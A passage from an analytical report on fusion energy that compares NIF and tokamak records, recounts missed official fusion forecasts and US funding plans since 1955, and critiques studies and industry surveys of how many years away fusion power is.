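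Livermore announced that the yield exceeded the energy the fuel had absorbed. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* reports that the capsule absorbed about 250 kilojoules, so the yield was five times as large. The yield was 0.7 times the energy in the laser beams and less than half a per cent of the electricity that the laser used. Only the comparison with electricity shows how far NIF is from supplying power.

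Thomas (2022), in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*, puts the electricity for each shot at about 300 megajoules. With that figure, NIF's main results look like this:

| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion yield (megajoules) | Scientific gain | Yield as a share of electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 1.1% |
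| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 | 2.9% |

The Belfer Center's comparison in the previous section implies that each shot uses about 400 megajoules of electricity, which would make the shares in the last column a quarter smaller. These shares also count fusion energy as heat, and a turbine would lose more than half of it when generating electricity. NIF's builders weren't aiming for efficiency, since its main purpose is to provide data on nuclear warheads without test explosions.

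Much of the improvement since 2021 has come from better targets and small changes to the laser. Thomas recounts that attempts in the months after the August 2021 shot were disappointing. The team then raised the laser energy, adjusted how the beams fired and improved the target design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) reports that the same laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules in December 2022 and 3.88 in July 2023, but two shots in October 2023 produced only 2.4 and 3.4.

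The record shot of April 2025 used a design that had yielded 5 megajoules in February. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the 70% increase to a better-made target and improved delivery of the laser energy. Researchers can use this sensitivity to seek higher yields, but it would be a problem for a power plant, which would have to fire about a dozen nearly identical shots every second. Two later shots, with equipment or samples added for weapons research, yielded 2.4 megajoules in June 2025 and 3.6 in October. They bring the number of shots with a gain above 1 to at least ten.

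Larger yields also put more strain on the machine. NIF's director reported in February 2026 that debris was damaging the final optics and that his team had temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). He blamed delays in funding for repairs. The team was refurbishing the 32 worst-affected of the 192 beamlines and planned to return to 2.05 megajoules later in the year.

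If funded, an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should allow yields above 30 megajoules from 2032. That would be a gain of more than 11, compared with the roughly 100 that a practical laser plant needs.

### Plasmas that last for minutes

Other laboratories have concentrated on duration. EAST's first plasma, in 2006, lasted about three seconds. On 20 January 2025 it held one for 1,066 seconds, almost 18 minutes, in high-confinement mode, a state in which the edge of the plasma insulates the rest unusually well. A few weeks later WEST, a French tokamak near the ITER site, sustained a plasma for 1,337 seconds, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear fusion records tumble*. In September 2026, when EAST's operators marked its twentieth anniversary, *EAST建成运行20周年 等离子体运行次数超过16万次* (Shuai and Chu, 2026) still listed the 1,066-second plasma as the latest milestone.

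Accounts of the EAST pulse's temperature differ. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) gives 100 million °C, while Nuclear Engineering International gives about 70 million. The electrons and nuclei in a tokamak can have different temperatures, so a single figure is little use for judging fusion unless it is clear which was measured. The best EAST plasma in Wurzel and Hsu's collection, from 2015, had nuclei at 2.1 keV, or about 24 million °C.

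The Chinese company Energy Singularity has since achieved a fairly long pulse in a tokamak whose magnets are all made with high-temperature superconducting tape, a newer material that allows stronger magnets. The company's *HH70 Tokamak Sustains 335-Second Steady-State Plasma* reports that pulses went from 120 seconds in January 2026 to 335 seconds after engineers cleaned the tokamak's inner walls, which reduced impurities in the plasma.

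### Why high gain and long pulses can't be added together

A power plant needs both gain and long duration in the same plasma. NIF has achieved gain, and EAST and WEST have sustained plasmas for long durations, but these separate results don't show that engineers only have to combine the two. Wurzel and Hsu don't combine a laboratory's best values from different shots, and there is even less reason to combine values from different machines.

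A hotter, denser plasma is harder to sustain because more heat has to leave through the walls. Huang (2026), in *Physics Understanding and Solutions to Key Issues*, reports that the EAST team injected 3.05 gigajoules during the 1,066 seconds. This is heating energy put into the plasma, whereas JET's 69 megajoules is fusion energy released. EAST's heating averaged 2.9 megawatts, about a twelfth of JET's during the 69-megajoule pulse. The ARIES-AT power plant design would have to remove 384 megawatts from its plasma for months, more than 130 times as much as EAST.

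The long pulses also haven't tested the effects of fusion itself. EAST and WEST don't run on tritium, so their walls receive very few of the 14.1 MeV neutrons that would damage a power plant. No long pulse has had a plasma heated mostly by helium from the fusion reaction, as it would be in a plant with a gain of 10 or 20. Operators would have less direct control over that heat than over heat from beams and radio waves.

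NIF has the opposite problem. The fuel in its August 2021 shot burned for about a tenth of a billionth of a second. To turn such shots into steady power, engineers would need a much more efficient laser that could fire many times a second, a supply of cheap, precise targets, and optics that could survive the debris. NIF's laser and targets come from decades of work on single shots and meet none of these requirements.

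### What the triple product leaves out

A 40,000-fold increase is real progress that no change of definition could explain. The triple product is also useful for comparing machines of the same type at similar temperatures, but it can mislead in other comparisons.

NIF's highest triple product, 1.7 × 10²², came from a shot in August 2017. It was more than 20 times TFTR's record, but the shot's gain was only 0.03. The August 2021 shot had 23 times the gain with a slightly lower triple product. Its fuel was at 10.9 keV, compared with 4.5 keV in 2017, and ignition at 10 keV requires only about a third of the triple product needed at 4 keV. Much of the extra heat came from the fusion burn, so the higher temperature was partly a result of ignition.

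After ignition, the triple product can fall as the gain rises, because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner and shortens the confinement time. For this reason, Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting NIF's triple product after August 2021, so their chart doesn't show the sixfold increase in NIF's gain since then.

The numbers for lasers and tokamaks aren't directly comparable either. In 2025 Wurzel and Hsu stopped dividing the measured burn time in laser experiments by three and raised the ignition threshold by the same factor. Most of the laser results on their chart tripled, though the experiments hadn't changed. They explain the revision clearly, and it doesn't affect whether a shot ignited, but a reader comparing the old and new charts could mistake the increase for progress.

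The triple product also does not measure tritium supply, wall damage or cost, so a machine could reach ITER's projected value and still be useless as a power station.

### Would the trend have predicted breakeven?

The trend would have been a poor guide even to when a tokamak would reach a gain of 1. The simple power balance described earlier puts the threshold at about 5 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³, which JET and TFTR both exceeded without breaking even. Wurzel and Hsu's threshold, which allows for impurities and the cooler edge of a real plasma, is about 1.1 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

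Suppose a forecaster had known the correct threshold and extended the records in the table above, using either the average doubling time since 1969 or the doubling time between the two latest rows:

| Year of forecast | Breakeven at the average pace since 1969 | Breakeven at the latest pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1983 | 1983 |
| 1984 | 1988 | 1992 |
| 1991 | 1993 | 1994 |
| 1995 | 1996 | 1999 |

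No tokamak had reached a gain of 1 by August 2026, so even the most cautious of these forecasts was at least 27 years too early. Using the latest pace made the forecasts more accurate because it captured some of the slowdown, but they still depended on another record being set. A curve that levelled off would have been more accurate, although in 1984 there was little reason to choose one.

For NIF, by contrast, extrapolation would have been too pessimistic. The facility's gain grew from about 0.008 in September 2013 to 0.09 in February 2021, doubling roughly every two years. At that pace, gain would have reached 1 in mid-2028, but it reached that level in December 2022, more than five years sooner. Gain rose faster than the earlier trend once the fuel began to heat itself strongly.

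The two errors probably have different causes. NIF already had its laser, so its team could try a new target within months, whereas a tokamak team that needed a better machine had to raise billions of dollars and then wait for construction. Extrapolating from past triple products doesn't account for whether anyone will pay for the next machine or how long it will take to build.

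## Official promises and missed dates, 1955 to 2012

The people who ran fusion programmes knew about budgets and building plans, which a trend line leaves out, but they missed their dates too. Some of these dates were forecasts, while others were goals that a government or laboratory set to organise its work or to win support. The dates also refer to different achievements, from scientific breakeven in a single shot to grid power.

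| Year | Who | What, and by when | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, Indian physicist | Forecast: a way to release fusion energy under control, by 1975 | None stated | No gain above 1 until 2022 |
| 1958 | Peter Thonemann, British physicist | Forecast: an answer by 1968 on whether fusion can generate electricity | None stated | Still no fusion power station |
| 1958 | Edward Teller, American physicist | Forecast: no practical importance before 2000 | None stated | Correct |
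| 1968 | David Rose, American engineer | Forecast: grid power between about 1993 and 2003 | Full-scale development starts by 1973 | None |
| 1971 | Richard Post, American physicist | Forecast: first applications in the 1980s | Five years of good results and a growing budget | None |
| 1976 | US programme plan, "aggressive" path | Projection: demonstration reactor in 1998 | Good results and far more money | Never built |
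| 1980 | US Congress | Goal: demonstration plant around 2000 | Budget doubles within seven years | Never built |
| 1983 | US Department of Energy | Goal: scientific breakeven at TFTR in 1986 | Not stated | Best gain 0.28, in 1994 |
| 1995 | US Department of Energy | Goal: demonstration reactor by about 2025 | Budget more than doubles | Never built |
| Before 2012 | National Ignition Facility (NIF) | Goal: ignition by September 2012 | Not stated | Reached in 2021 or 2022, depending on the definition |

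### The example of fission

Bhabha made his forecast as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He argued that no known law of physics ruled out controlled fusion, and that although the technical problems were "formidable", less than fifteen years had passed since Fermi's first chain reaction (reprinted in IAEA, 2008). He therefore expected a method of controlling fusion to be found "within the next two decades". TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that his talk caused the biggest stir of the conference's first week.

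At the next Geneva conference, in 1958, a journalist asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now. "Twenty minus two", he answered, according to Modern Power Systems. The magazine also reports that another leading nuclear spokesman of the time said new technologies normally took about twenty years to reach practical use.

Fusion in 1955 was less advanced than fission had been in 1942, though the comparison between them assumed they were at about the same stage. In 1942 Fermi had a pile that sustained its own reaction at room temperature, while fusion researchers in 1955 could hold a hot plasma for only a tiny fraction of a second. Outsiders had little chance of spotting the difference, because most fusion research was secret until 1958. In July 1955 TIME reported that some American power companies feared fusion would make their planned uranium stations obsolete before they were finished.

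Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the 1958 conference, told the IAEA that journalists wouldn't accept "we don't know" as an answer. He said scientists told them "20 years or more" because nobody could predict what would happen that far ahead. Looking back, he thought giving any number might have been a mistake.

### ZETA: neutrons from the wrong source

ZETA was a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory. It passed a strong current through deuterium gas, which heated the gas and squeezed it into a thin column called a pinch. In 1957 it began to produce neutrons, as deuterium should when it is hot enough to fuse. The width of the lines in the plasma's spectrum suggested a temperature of up to 5 million °C, roughly enough to account for the neutrons, so the two measurements seemed to agree.

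Early in 1958 Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that a controlled nuclear reaction had taken place in ZETA. One British headline read "A sun of our own – and it's made in Britain!"

Neutrons show that some nuclei have fused, but not that the whole plasma is hot. In a hot plasma the nuclei move in every direction, so the neutrons have the same average energy whichever way they leave. If an electric field instead drives a few nuclei along the tube, neutrons leaving in that direction carry more energy than those leaving the opposite way. A Harwell group under the physicist Basil Rose compared the two directions and found a difference. Instabilities had created electric fields that drove a few nuclei into the rest of the gas, much as the accelerators of the 1930s had done. The team had also misinterpreted the spectral lines, because turbulence widens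 them just as heat does. Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958.

Soviet physicists had met the same problem earlier. According to the IAEA booklet, Lev Artsimovich, who led their programme, had measured neutrons that came from instabilities in a pinch. His superior, Igor Kurchatov, lectured at Harwell on the Soviet pinch experiments in April 1956, almost two years before Cockcroft spoke to the press.

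Even if the neutrons had come from a hot plasma, ZETA would have been far from breakeven, let alone a power station. Cockcroft told the Geneva conference that September that the origin of the neutrons mattered less than whether a plasma would stay stable as researchers put in more energy, and whether it could eventually release as much energy as it received. He agreed with Thonemann that this might take ten years, and that it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was feasible.

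Teller was more cautious because he considered the plant as well as the plasma. He expected radiation to damage the plant's materials, and thought that this and other difficulties might make fusion energy too expensive to use before the end of the twentieth century. He added that this view might be "much too conservative".

### What only bigger machines could reveal

Hannes Alfvén, the Swedish physicist who chaired a session at Geneva in 1958, compared confinement to locking a door only to find that "the plasma is going out of the window". Researchers would suppress one instability and then discover a weaker one that the first had hidden. They couldn't have listed the problems in advance, because many appeared only in plasmas hotter or longer-lived than any they had made.

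By 1971 Post thought that building larger machines would solve the remaining problems. If particles leak out by diffusion, the time they take to escape grows with the square of the machine's dimensions, so doubling its width makes the plasma last four times as long. Even a plasma that leaked ten times too fast would need a machine only about three times as wide. The arithmetic was reasonable, but the conclusion depended on the leak following the same law in a hotter plasma.

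Nobody had yet tested that assumption five years later, when American officials drew up a timetable for a demonstration reactor. The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives the temperature of the nuclei as 0.5 to 1.5 keV in tokamaks of the day and about 10 keV in a reactor. It also warns that theory predicted a significant change in how plasma loses heat once the electrons passed 1 to 2 keV. When teams later heated tokamaks with powerful beams, they found that the plasma held its heat less well as the heating power rose. The high-confinement mode, which German researchers discovered in 1982, made up for part of the loss.

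The theta pinch, which squeezes plasma with a current in coils wrapped around it, also looked promising but never led to a power plant. Post counted one at Los Alamos among the three experiments that most encouraged him. Hintz's laboratory at Jülich reached 10 keV with a theta pinch in 1971, but his group concluded that scaling the machine up to a reactor would be unrealistic, and turned to tokamaks. The American plan of 1976 still included a possible theta-pinch power plant by 2007, although according to the plan a straight one would have to be many kilometres long unless someone found a way to plug its ends.

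### TFTR and its changing target

Expectations for TFTR, the large American tokamak, grew while it was under construction. The 1976 plan lists its objectives as producing energy from deuterium and tritium, reaching 5 to 10 keV, and achieving a density times confinement time of at least 10¹⁹ s/m³. It doesn't list breakeven. In 1981 a congressional committee expected TFTR to provide the "first major demonstration of scientific breakeven". GAO, which audits for Congress, reported in *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) that the energy department hoped to reach breakeven in 1986.

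TFTR's record plasma, at 43 keV, was far hotter than the 1976 objective, and its density times confinement time was nearly twice the required value, so the machine met its written specification. Its best gain was still only 0.28, eight years after the hoped-for date, which missed the target politicians had in mind.

Later accounts can also be vaguer about breakeven. Stephen Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, and his *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* says that TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60 reached conditions "approximating" scientific breakeven. This wording is generous to TFTR, and JT-60's figure is only an estimate because the machine never used tritium.

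### Why officials kept giving dates

Congress encouraged early dates by adding money. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces 42 years of committee reports. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, told a committee that it might demonstrate scientific feasibility by 1980 if it had enough money, and Congress gave it more than it had requested. In 1974 the commission postponed its demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. The committee raised the funding it authorised and told the commission to speed up. Two years later officials said that at the pace the administration preferred, the reactor would not be ready until 2005 to 2010. The committee found "this slippage to be unacceptable" and again added money.

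In 1984 the energy department told a House committee that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, and the committee expressed concern. Congress had already begun to reduce funding, and Rowberg thinks the cost of so many more years was probably a major reason why it shifted the programme towards basic science. He finds no target dates in Congress's reports after the late 1980s.

These missed dates don't show that officials lied. Several attached conditions to their dates, and the physicists among them often believed that fusion was close. Post admitted in 1971 that optimism had led his field to "premature rejoicing" before, and then gave an optimistic forecast. But when several dates are defensible and only the early ones bring in money, committees are likely to hear the early ones.

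### The 1976 plan: five budgets and five dates

The best evidence for the view that fusion is late because governments didn't pay for it comes from the 1976 plan. It sets out five funding paths, which it calls Logics, and says when each might lead to a demonstration reactor. The costs are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 to the year the reactor starts:

| Path | Description | Demonstration reactor | Total cost (billions) |
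|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Possibly never | Not given |
| Logic II | Growing budget, new projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 |
| Logic III | "Aggressive", many problems tackled at once | 1998 | $15.5 |
| Logic IV | "Accelerated", money a secondary limit | 1993 | $14.8 |
| Logic V | "Maximum effective effort" | About 1990 | $20.1 |

Going faster would have saved money, up to a point. Each year of delay would have added a year of laboratory running costs, so Logic IV would have cost less in total than Logic II despite much larger early budgets.

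Logic III, the reference case, required TFTR to start in 1981, an ignition test reactor in 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Each path depended on physics results as well as funding. Under Logic III, good results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, pessimistic ones would delay it to 2005, and poor ones would lead to a reassessment in 1982.

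The Office of Technology Assessment's *Data for Figures*, from a research office that served Congress, gives the budgets that the American magnetic fusion programme actually received. With its price indices, they can be converted into the plan's 1978 dollars:

| Fiscal year | Logic II (millions) | Logic III (millions) | Actual (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 | $410 | $332 |
| 1981 | $386 | $648 | $290 |
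| 1984 | $413 | $648 | $264 |
| 1987 | $573 | $835 | $163 |
| Total, 1978–87 | about $4,000 | about $6,400 | about $2,700 |

For the first two years the programme had more money than Logic II required. Then its budget grew more slowly than inflation, and from 1985 Congress and the administration cut it in nominal terms as well. Over the decade the programme received about two-thirds of what Logic II required and two-fifths of what Logic III required.

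### The 1980 Act

The US Congress tried to restore the faster timetable by law. Its *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant, which would not have to compete on price, "at the turn of the twenty-first century". The Act stated that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and that the faster programme would require the budget to double within seven years.

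But it didn't provide that money. It authorised spending only for 1981, at whatever level the ordinary annual bill set, and left the increases to later Congresses. The energy department had opposed an earlier version as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). In his signing statement, President Carter (1980) called the final text "a reasonable approach".

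Funding fell behind the Act's plan almost at once. GAO calculated that the Act implied $616 million for 1983, but the programme received $466 million. For 1988 the Act implied $788 million, but the administration asked for $346 million. By April 1983 the department had dropped the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It planned instead to build one intermediate machine and leave industry to judge the commercial prospects.

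In 1995, the US Department of Energy aimed to have a demonstration fusion reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040. The American Institute of Physics reported that a review panel found this goal reasonable if the money was available. The plan needed annual spending to rise from $366 million to $860 million. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a prototype power plant might take several tens of billions of dollars over several decades. Congress then cut the fusion programme's budget by about 40%.

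### What the "fusion never" graph shows

A graph that circulates widely online redraws the 1976 funding paths, labels the lowest one "fusion never" and plots actual spending beneath them all. In recent dollars, the fastest path needed about $9 billion a year and the lowest about $1 billion. The physicist Steven Cowley told the New Yorker, in an interview quoted by the blogger Steger (2021), that actual spending had been close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there".

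The graph correctly shows that the United States didn't pay for any of the paths that led to a reactor, but its label is stronger than the plan's wording. The planners wrote that at the pace of Logic I a practical system "might never be built", and their cost tables cover only the other four paths. They also didn't claim that a given budget guaranteed a given date. They wrote that the country could aim for the same date with less money if it accepted more risk, by building each machine before settling all the questions the previous one was meant to answer.

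The forecasters nevertheless have a good defence, because Rose, Post and the 1976 planners all gave conditional dates and their conditions were not met. Nobody built the ignition test reactor due in 1985. Rowberg notes that Congress's support led to no major new facility after 1983, and the department shut down its large mirror machine, the main alternative to the tokamak, when budgets levelled off. Windridge thinks that political will and funding didn't match researchers' ambitions, although she was a consultant to a private fusion company that presents itself as a faster alternative.

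### Would the money have been enough?

An unmet condition excuses a missed date, but the date may still have been unrealistic. The 1976 planners scheduled the decision on the ignition test reactor for 1979, two years before TFTR was due to start, so they would have committed to a design before seeing how a large tokamak behaved. Given what later experiments showed about strongly heated plasmas, that first design could easily have been too small.

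Congress did fund TFTR, so it was a test of the plan. The plan called for it to be finished in mid-1981 for $228 million. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half late, and GAO gives its cost as $314 million, 38% more than planned. Neither overrun is extraordinary for a new kind of machine, but TFTR was the first and best understood of the four steps to the demonstration reactor.

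The argument also looks weaker if one counts other countries. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures show that Japan and the European Community together spent more than the United States between 1980 and 1986. The three programmes' combined budgets come to about $4.3 billion in 1978 dollars, converted with American price indices, which is one and a half times what Logic II required for those years and about nine-tenths of what Logic III required. This comparison overstates the combined effort, because exchange rates distort it and each programme built its own large tokamak instead of paying for the next step. Still, the planners had expected sums of this size to be enough for the American programme to succeed on its own, and none of the three large tokamaks reached breakeven.

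Lack of money explains why the United States had no demonstration reactor in 1998. It is much more doubtful that one would have worked by then, even with the money. Bhabha's forecast can't be defended by pointing to a lack of funding, because it came with no conditions.

### The ignition campaign at NIF

NIF is a better test of what happens when a fusion project gets the money it needs. The American nuclear weapons programme paid for the laser, which cost about $3.5 billion, so it didn't depend on the fusion energy budget. The laser began operating in 2009, and the National Ignition Campaign, a joint effort by several laboratories, had until 30 September 2012 to achieve ignition.

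The campaign's researchers were confident because computer simulations, which had been checked against experiments on smaller lasers, predicted that the chosen target would ignite. The laser compressed the fuel almost as much as planned, but the pressure in the hot centre was less than half of what ignition needed. The shots also produced several times fewer neutrons than predicted. A year after the missed deadline, the best gain was still only about 0.008.

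To find out why, researchers had to measure the implosions as well as the yield. Images showed that the capsules collapsed unevenly. X-rays from the hot centre revealed that plastic from the capsule had mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Researchers later used images to trace some of the damage to the thin membrane that held the capsule in place. The X-rays that drove the implosion were also weaker than predicted, partly because plasma inside the metal can scattered laser light back out. Modellers had been reducing the laser power in their simulations to match the measured implosions, which improved the fit but did not explain where the energy had gone.

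In 2013 the team changed the laser pulse so that it began more strongly. This compressed the fuel less, but small defects on the capsule grew more slowly, and the yield rose several-fold. Windridge reports that by 2018 the laser could deliver 2.15 million joules, above its design value of 1.8 million, but the best yield was still less than a thirtieth of what ignition required. NIF reached ignition nine or ten years after the deadline, depending on how ignition is defined.

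At Harwell, one further measurement exposed the error within months. NIF had several faults that made one another worse, and its simulations underestimated the effect of each. More money might have paid for more shots and better instruments, but nobody at NIF knew in 2009 which faults to look for.

### Forecasts that people remember

The failed forecasts in the table are famous partly because they failed. Two more cautious statements gave no date that anyone could later mock. In 1958 an IAEA deputy director general, H. de Laboulaye, told his chief in an internal memo that industrial fusion was "very far away". A few years later, Artsimovich compared his field to a sinner in Purgatory and declined to say how long it would have to stay there.

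People can misremember a cautious forecast as a bold one. The foreword to the IAEA booklet says that Teller predicted fusion energy would be possible before the end of the twentieth century, and that this was unlikely to come true. But the same booklet quotes Teller as saying that economic use might not be possible by then.

The joke that fusion is always 30 years away is weak evidence, because the earliest printed example Popik gives in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* is from 1990, when the first optimistic dates had already passed. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) draws on his sixty years in plasma physics to propose a harsher version, in which the reactor was ten years away when the research was ten years old, twenty years away when the research was twenty years old, and so on.

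The official American dates don't follow either rule closely. They stayed roughly 20 to 30 years ahead from the mid-1970s until the early 1980s, when the department began to speak of 40 or 50 years. A date that is always 30 years away moves back one year every year, and under Turchi's rule it moves back two. Between 1974 and 1995, the date for a demonstration reactor moved from the late 1990s to about 2025, or roughly 1.3 years for every year that passed.

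That figure depends on which two dates one chooses, and it describes only one country. The dates also aren't independent, because Congress based its 1980 goal partly on the 1976 plan, which was prepared in consultation with many of the same physicists who made their own forecasts, including Rose. The ten entries in the table therefore provide fewer than ten separate tests of expert judgement. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of all the forecasts that fusion researchers made in a given year, including the unremarkable ones.

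## What experts and forecasters have said about the wait

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 with estimates of how far away fusion was. They concluded that the phrase "fusion is always 30 years away" is "proven wrong, technically speaking", but their data don't support so firm a claim.

### Four numbers from 45 publications

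Takeda and his colleagues searched three academic databases for fusion terms combined with phrases such as "years away" and "always years". They preferred peer-reviewed articles but also accepted reports, conference papers and opinion pieces. They recorded the wait stated in each text, using the midpoint if the author gave a range. They judged from the context whether the author meant a commercial plant or a demonstration plant, which would be the first to send power to the grid. This produced 49 estimates, 23 for a demonstration plant and 26 for a commercial plant.

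They fitted straight lines and curves to these waits. The four figures in their conclusion match the curve for a demonstration plant at ten-year steps. Adding each wait to its year gives the date that scientists were supposedly expecting:

| Year | Fitted wait (years) | Implied date | Movement of the date over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 19 years later |
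| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 9.5 years later |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | None |

Over thirty years, the forecast wait for fusion power fell by a year and a half, so the expected date became 28.5 years later. This is close to the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. The evidence of progress comes from the last decade, when the expected date did not change.

### How to get a slip rate from a regression

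A target date's slip rate is the number of years it moves for each calendar year that passes. It is 0 if the forecast stays on schedule and 1 if the event always remains equally far away. If $W(t)$ is the wait that people state in year $t$, the date they expect is $D(t) = t + W(t)$. For a straight line with slope $b$, the slip rate is therefore

$$s = \frac{dD}{dt} = 1 + b$$

A forecast on schedule loses ten years of waiting per decade, so $b$ is −1. The straight line that Takeda and colleagues fitted for a demonstration plant loses only 2.5 years per decade, and the one for a commercial plant loses 4.3. The slip rates are

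$$\text{Demonstration:}\quad 1 - 0.252 \approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad \text{Commercial:}\quad 1 - 0.432 \approx 0.57$$

(One sentence in the paper gives the two slopes the wrong way round. Refitting the listed quotations gives −0.252 for a demonstration plant, so the paper's table is right.)

On these fitted lines, a demonstration plant was 21 years away in 2022 and a commercial plant was 34 years away. Both waits are getting shorter, but at these rates they would not reach zero until around 2100.

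Neither slope is statistically significant. If expectations had no trend, chance would produce slopes at least this steep about 21% of the time for a demonstration plant and 17% for a commercial one. The 95% confidence interval for the demonstration slip rate runs from about 0.35 to 1.15. It excludes 0, which would mean that forecasts stayed on schedule, but includes 1, which would mean that the wait never got shorter, as in the joke. The commercial interval runs from just below 0 to about 1.2, so it includes both values.

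The curves fit better than the straight lines, accounting for 34% and 45% of the variation in the waits compared with 7% and 8%, and both curves are statistically significant. Takeda and colleagues take them to mean that scientists were optimistic until the 1980s, grew pessimistic until the early 2000s and have since regained confidence. But the demonstration curve is a parabola, and extending it gives a wait of zero in both 1981 and 2031, although in 1981 the official American goal for a demonstration plant was about twenty years away.

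The rising half of that curve depends almost entirely on one quotation, the only one of the 23 demonstration waits from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 Livermore report, which says in the past tense that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". Without it, the straight line is more than twice as steep, with a slip rate of about 0.43, and the trend is significant (p ≈ 0.02). So there is fair evidence that stated waits have shortened since 2000, but almost none about how optimistic scientists were before then.

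### Jokes counted as forecasts

Eleven of the 26 commercial waits are versions of the joke. For example, the physicist Francis Chen published a book in 2011 to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, and the table lists it as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues reason that authors who repeat a number probably share the sentiment behind it, which may be true of some authors but not of those arguing against it. The search phrases also made papers that repeat the joke easier to find than papers that simply named a year.

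As one would expect, repeated jokes make the wait look more constant than it was. Leaving out all eleven jokes lowers the commercial slip rate from 0.57 to about 0.40. The other fifteen waits range so widely, from 10 to 81 years, that this trend isn't statistically significant either (p ≈ 0.23).

Some entries aren't independent of each other, and others measure something other than the expected wait for fusion power. A textbook said in 2005 that a plant could be supplying the grid "within 30 years", and its 2012 edition repeated this, so the forecast slipped seven years in seven, a slip rate of exactly 1. Two of the commercial waits, 70 and 50 years, come from Stephen Dean's 2005 history of the American programme. One 15-year demonstration wait is the wait for the first burning plasma, which fusion itself keeps hot but which needn't produce any electricity. One eight-year estimate is actually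 a minimum, taken from a statement that no grid would have fusion power until the 2030s "at the earliest".

Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their review wasn't systematic and that opinion and bias affect such statements. Takeda repeated the result in May 2026 in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, where he also said he had co-founded a fusion engineering company. He compared the 28.3-year forecast of two decades earlier with the 17.8 years he said scientists believe "now", and left out the 19.3 years of a decade before that. The 17.8-year forecast was by then four years old, so if it had stayed on schedule, the remaining wait would have been about 14 years.

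### What fusion companies expect

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has surveyed private fusion companies every year since 2021. In the first survey, most expected fusion to supply the grid in the 2030s, as Banks (2021) reported in *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s*. The latest survey, from July 2026, covered 56 companies, and 71% expected a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid "by the 2030s", according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

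Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) describes this as growing confidence, because the figure in 2021 was just over two-thirds. But in surveys between those years, the share expecting grid power in the 2030s or earlier was 88% in 2023, according to a Fusion Industry Association presentation (2024), and 84% in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. If "by the 2030s" means by the end of that decade, the share fell by 13 percentage points in the latest year.

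That fall amounts to about seven companies, and the sample changed. CleanTech Alliance's *The 2026 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2026) says that six companies joined the survey and three withdrew. This turnover probably makes the survey more optimistic, because companies that give up on fusion stop answering, and new ones have usually just persuaded investors that their plans will work.

The 2025 survey is more informative because the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) gives the number of answers for each period. It put two questions to companies about their own plans and two about the whole industry:

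| Event | By 2035 | 2036–2040 | After 2040 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own "commercially viable pilot plant" operates | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| The company delivers power to the grid | 31 | 6 | 4 | 41 |
| Any fusion plant delivers electricity to the grid | 24 | 14 | 7 | 45 |
| Any fusion plant is cheap or efficient enough to be commercially viable | 15 | 14 | 15 | 44 |

Of the 53 companies in the survey, 31 expected to supply the grid themselves by 2035, but 24 expected any plant to do so by then. The FIA says such differences arise because different companies answered each question. That is just possible for the two grid questions, because eight companies skipped the one about any plant. If all eight were among the 31, the other 23 could all be among the 24.

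The explanation fails for commercial viability. Forty companies expected their own pilot plant to be viable by 2035, but only 15 said that any plant would be viable by then. Nine companies skipped the question about any plant, so at least 31 of the 40 answered it. At least 16 companies therefore expected their own plant to be commercially viable by 2035 while also saying that no plant would be.

The companies probably read "commercially viable" in two ways. The FIA's foreword describes the pilot plants as capable of producing net energy, while the question about the industry mentions cost and efficiency. A headline saying that most companies expect "commercially viable" fusion by 2035 is accurate only if the phrase means producing net energy.

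The dates also depended on money the companies hadn't raised. The 29 companies that gave a figure needed a median of about $700 million more to deliver a plant. Together they needed $77 billion, eight times what the whole industry had received.

### What forecasters and investors imply

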